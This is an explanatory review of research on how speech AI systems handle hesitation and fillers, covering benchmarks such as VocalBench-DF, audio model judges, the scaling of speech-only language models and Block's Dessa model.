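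Natural hesitation depends on what the speaker is doing at that moment. When the politicians studied by Porupski and colleagues spoke one syllable per second faster than their own average, they produced 35% fewer filled pauses, such as "um". Between habitually fast and slow speakers, the difference was only 12% for each syllable per second. The researchers infer that filled pauses mostly reflect the difficulty of planning what to say next. But part of the link between speed and pauses comes from how they measured speed. They used the full length of the recording, so every "um" lowered the speaker's measured speed.

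The politicians in these parliaments also produced more filled pauses, such as "um", when their language was more positive than usual. The increase was 3 to 6% for each additional point on a scale of positivity from 0 to 5.

Synthetic hesitation can still sound convincing. Lee and colleagues used their data to train SpokenUS, a simulated customer for testing voice agents. Raters gave it an average of 4.06 out of 5 for voice quality, conversational flow and spoken behaviour, compared with 3.67 for recordings of real people with the same goals. The real and simulated customers had different conversations, so the raters were not comparing voices alone. But the real people hesitated for real reasons and still scored lower, which suggests that we can't tell from ratings of realism whether a hesitation has a cause.

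SpokenUS is more useful for testing whether an agent gets the details right. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini scored 24.3 points lower at recording what the customer wanted when it received SpokenUS's speech through a recogniser instead of the exact text. With a simulated customer based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the drop was 3.7 points. Agents tended to accept the recogniser's mistakes without checking, especially when the customer had been disfluent around the detail. A question such as "Did you say Tuesday?" would have made sense whatever the reason for the hesitation.

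### When a pause should change the answer

*VocalBench-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 22 speech models give the same answer to a disfluent question as to a fluent one. It added fillers, silences and other disruptions at random to 2,300 general knowledge questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A score of 1 means that the model was as accurate with disfluent speech as with fluent speech. The last column shows a cascaded system in which Whisper transcribed the question and GPT-4o answered it.

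| What the researchers added | Average of 22 models | GPT-4o-audio | Whisper and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Silent pauses | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Repeated sounds or words | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| A different question, then a correction | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Irrelevant talk before the question | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

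Fillers and pauses did fairly little harm. Repeated sounds did more, depending on where they occurred. The models averaged 0.95 when a whole word was repeated, 0.72 when the first sound of a word was repeated, as in "ca-ca-capital", and 0.65 when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. This matters to the people Liu and colleagues had in mind, who stutter or whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease or a stroke. All the speech was synthetic, so scores for real speakers may differ.

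Liu and colleagues also compare the models' overall average of 0.82 with a human score of 0.97. But the human participants only judged whether they could make out the meaning of the speech. They didn't answer the questions, so the gap is weak evidence of how much better a human listener would do.

The cascaded system averaged 0.95 over all the conditions, including three with background noise. Of the 22 models, only Kimi-Audio scored higher, at 0.98. The benchmark therefore suits a system that discards hesitation. *Hear2Act* rewards systems that use it, because its assistants have to keep searching when the user sounds doubtful.

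Both demands are reasonable, because they apply to different requests. A pause in a question about the capital of France shouldn't affect the answer. But whether to book a flight depends on what the traveller wants, and a pause before "That could work..." is evidence about that. An assistant may need to do both in one conversation. If the traveller says "Is there, um, a flight on Thursday?", it should ignore the "um" and look up Thursday flights, then listen for doubt when the traveller responds to one.

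The meaning of a delay also depends on the speaker. If someone who stutters takes a long time to say "yes", the delay normally isn't a sign of reluctance, even when the question is about what they want.

Optimising for only one of these demands may make the other harder to meet. Kimi-Audio was the best model on VocalBench-DF, but in *ParaS2S* it was worse at matching its replies to the speaker's tone than a pipeline that read only the transcript. This is weak evidence of a conflict because it comes from one model, and especially because Kimi-Audio did much better than the pipeline after further training.

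A good test would put the same hesitation into both kinds of request and credit only a model that responded differently to each. VocalBench-DF's recordings would not be enough, because none of their inserted pauses resembles a second of silence before an answer. The pauses come between words and last at most 0.9 seconds, even at the most severe level.

### Learning fillers from written dialogue

Language models learn mostly from written text, in which "uh" is rare. *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Wang, Lao and colleagues, 2025) tests what changes when a model trains further on conversation transcripts that keep such words. The transcripts came from English telephone calls and map-reading tasks, and from a Japanese collection of about the same size, roughly 150,000 utterances. The models were BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B.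 Depending on the model, the training task was to fill in hidden fillers and backchannels, predict the next token or predict where speakers change.

Before and after this training, the researchers collected the model's internal states for the 15 most common fillers and backchannels in each language. They sorted the uses of each word into clusters and measured how distinct the clusters were with a silhouette score. For a single use of a word, this is

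s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other uses in its own cluster and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

All four models had higher average scores after training. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to distinguish between uses of the same word. For example, the Japanese "un" can express agreement or hesitation.

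The result doesn't show that the clusters match those uses. They could reflect the topic, or which collection a conversation came from. Wang and colleagues also expected the number of clusters to rise if it had been small and fall if it had been large, and a prediction that loose is easy to confirm. When they gave the models more of the surrounding conversation, the clusters generally became less distinct. If the clusters separated agreement from hesitation, we might expect context to make them clearer. The researchers suggest that the surrounding words dilute the representation of the filler. To settle the question, somebody would have to label how each "un" was used and test whether a probe could recover the labels.

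The training had a clearer effect on what the models wrote. When they continued a dialogue, they generally used more fillers and backchannels, and a wider variety of them. Llama-3 had hardly produced any before training. The continuations were also mostly closer to what the speakers had said. But a model can learn where people tend to say "uh" without learning what a hesitant user wants. A short, casual "uh" and a long, worried one also look the same in a transcript.

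### Whether model judges hear what they grade

Benchmarks increasingly use audio-language models to grade spoken replies, as *WavBench* did. A judge that can't detect differences in delivery can't reward a model for getting the delivery right. Jeon and colleagues tested whether judges can detect such differences, using 5,175 pairs of recordings. For each pair, the judge received an instruction, such as to stress a particular word, and had to choose the clip that followed it better or call a tie. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions about emphasis, where guessing would score 33%.

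| Judge | One clip stresses the word | Neither clip does | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.3 | 76.0 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.3 | 19.3 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 74.5 | 15.3 | 43.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 79.3 | 9.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.1 | 10.2 | 36.7 |
| SpeechJudge | 63.0 | 4.7 | 32.9 |

All five judges could detect emphasis to some extent. When only one of the two clips stressed the word, they picked it more often than the 50% expected by chance. But when both clips failed to stress it, they usually still picked a winner. If a developer used such a judge to compare two assistants that both stress the wrong word, it would probably rate one of them better. Training on those ratings would then reward something other than emphasis.

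The order of the clips also affected the verdicts. SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare how natural voices sound, was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the better clip came second.

Judges were much better at comparing speaking rate. Gemini was right on 88.9% of those pairs and people on 91.0%. However, there were no ties, so guessing would score 50%. Jeon and colleagues suggest that models handle qualities spread over a whole utterance better than qualities confined to a single word. Hesitation can be spread out, as in a slow reply, or brief, as in one "um", and the benchmark doesn't test it directly.

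Jeon and colleagues also conclude that judges rely too much on the words when they assess speaking style, such as whispering or sounding sad. Gemini scored 83.8% on style when the two clips had the same words and 36.6% when the words differed. Part of this gap probably comes from ties, which every judge found difficult and which must have been more common among the pairs with different words. Half of all the style pairs were ties, but most of the same-words pairs can't have been, because SpeechJudge got 65.6% of those pairs right and only 1.7% of the style ties.

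The two Gemini and GPT models in this test are older than today's best. Until somebody runs similar checks on newer judges, small differences between models' delivery scores are hard to trust. *ParaS2S* avoids some of the problem by grading from written notes on the tone.

### Models that learn from speech alone

Transcripts leave out most of the delivery, and labels and synthetic voices can misrepresent it. One way to avoid all three is to train only on recordings of people talking. In 2021, Lakhotia and colleagues proposed "textless" language processing, inspired by how young children learn to speak before they can read. They converted speech into a sequence of units and trained a language model to predict the next one, as with text.

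These models learn language slowly. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 of them, with up to 823 million parameters, and compared them with the Pythia text models. They tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, and to a story's real ending than to a wrong one. The wrong ending either came from another story, which tests whether the model keeps to the topic, or was on topic but didn't make sense.

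Up to a point, performance rose in proportion to Cᵞ, where C is the amount of computation used in training and γ is how quickly a model benefits from more of it. For grammar, γ was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. Ten times the computation therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, an increase of about 16%. For the same increase, a speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021) times the computation, or about 1,400 times.

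| Test | γ for text | γ for speech | Speech computation needed to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400 times |
| Keeping to the topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36 times |
| Sensible ending | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500 times |

The best speech model chose the sensible ending 56.7% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The largest Pythia model in the comparison, with eight times as many parameters, scored 76.2%, and people scored 79.9%.

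Cuervo and Marxer found that speech models understood stories better when trained on *Tiny Stories*, a set of simple tales read by a synthetic voice, than on the same amount of audiobooks. They think this is because a model can process only about a dozen spoken sentences at once, which is enough for a whole tale but only a fragment of a novel. The tales began as synthetic text, so some of the progress of "textless" models came from text read aloud with little natural delivery.

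Later work also found that speech takes more training data. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, as computation grows, the best amount of audio data grows faster than the best model size, probably because each audio token contains less information than a text token. According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), nearly all modern speech models trained on millions of hours start from a text model or train on text too.

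Adding text to the training data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) describes a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on both speech and text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, the model scored 39.0% on spoken items and 46.3% on written ones.

Sounding expressive seems easier to learn than making sense. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model, trained without text, that produces emotional speech in several voices and languages but still can't stay coherent for long. None of these comparisons tests whether a model understands another speaker's tone. Cuervo and Marxer's models could have shown little of that understanding anyway, because they used only 500 different speech units, which lose much of the pitch and loudness.

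### Dessa

In October 2026, Block presented a full-duplex model trained only on human conversation. Block's *Dessa* describes training it without text or any existing model. Block trained the model on a single rack of Nvidia processors, and it runs on a high-end laptop.

The evidence for Dessa's abilities is a set of recorded conversations. In one, Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence as soon as something is funny. In another, it gasps at a surprise and answers in a tearful voice. When someone asks it to speak up, it gets louder, which Block says nobody taught it to do. Block also says Dessa hears sarcasm, a frustrated sigh and a voice cracking with sadness.

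In the clip most relevant to hesitation, the other speaker can't remember the title of a film, and Dessa finishes the sentence. It treats the pause as a search for a word, much like the interviewer who supplied "Tutor to Women Students". But some people who pause want time to remember for themselves, like the man who eventually came up with *Lord of the Flies*. One successful clip can't show how often Dessa would interrupt such people.

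Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, describes Dessa as a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. Block's announcement contains no benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how Dessa compares with GPT-Live or any other system at waiting through pauses, recognising doubt or acting on it. The demonstrations are good evidence that a model trained only on speech can hold a lively conversation, but much weaker evidence that it understands what people leave unsaid, because a well-timed "ooh" can sound attentive even when the model hasn't understood.

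Block's one figure on efficiency is that Dessa learned from hundreds of times fewer words than a large language model. This doesn't contradict Cuervo and Marxer, who measured computation. Block estimates that a spoken word takes up thousands of times more data than a written one, so a model could train on few words and still need a lot of computation. The figure also means little without a test of how much language Dessa learned, and Block lists its efficiency compared with text among the open questions.

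### Predicting sound instead of strings

A recording includes the delivery that a transcript leaves out, but a model trained only on recordings still has to infer intentions from form. That applies to Dessa too, although Block hasn't explained exactly how it trained the model.

In real conversation, unlike in speech with artificial hesitation, a speaker's hesitation can be related to what they say next. A traveller who hesitates over a night flight may go on to ask about earlier ones, so a model that detects the hesitation can predict the next words better. In the invented figures used earlier, one user in four is reluctant, and 60% of reluctant users but only 10% of the others pause before answering. If reluctant users always go on to object and the others never do, a model that ignores the pause has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether an objection is coming, while a model that uses it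 has 0.64 bits. Training would reward this reduction of 0.17 bits per answer. If software had inserted the pauses at random, using them would not reduce the uncertainty.

That reward is small compared with everything else a speech model has to predict. According to the curve that Cuervo and Marxer fitted to their results, even an ideal model would have an average penalty of 1.73 per speech unit. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is about 2.5 bits per unit, or 62 bits per second of speech. A model may need to train on a great many hesitant answers before such a small reward affects what it learns.

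The next words are also an imperfect guide to what the speaker wanted. Some reluctant travellers take the night flight without objecting and complain later to somebody else. If the travel agent in the recording missed the customer's hesitation and the customer said no more about it, the model learns from that conversation to book the flight.
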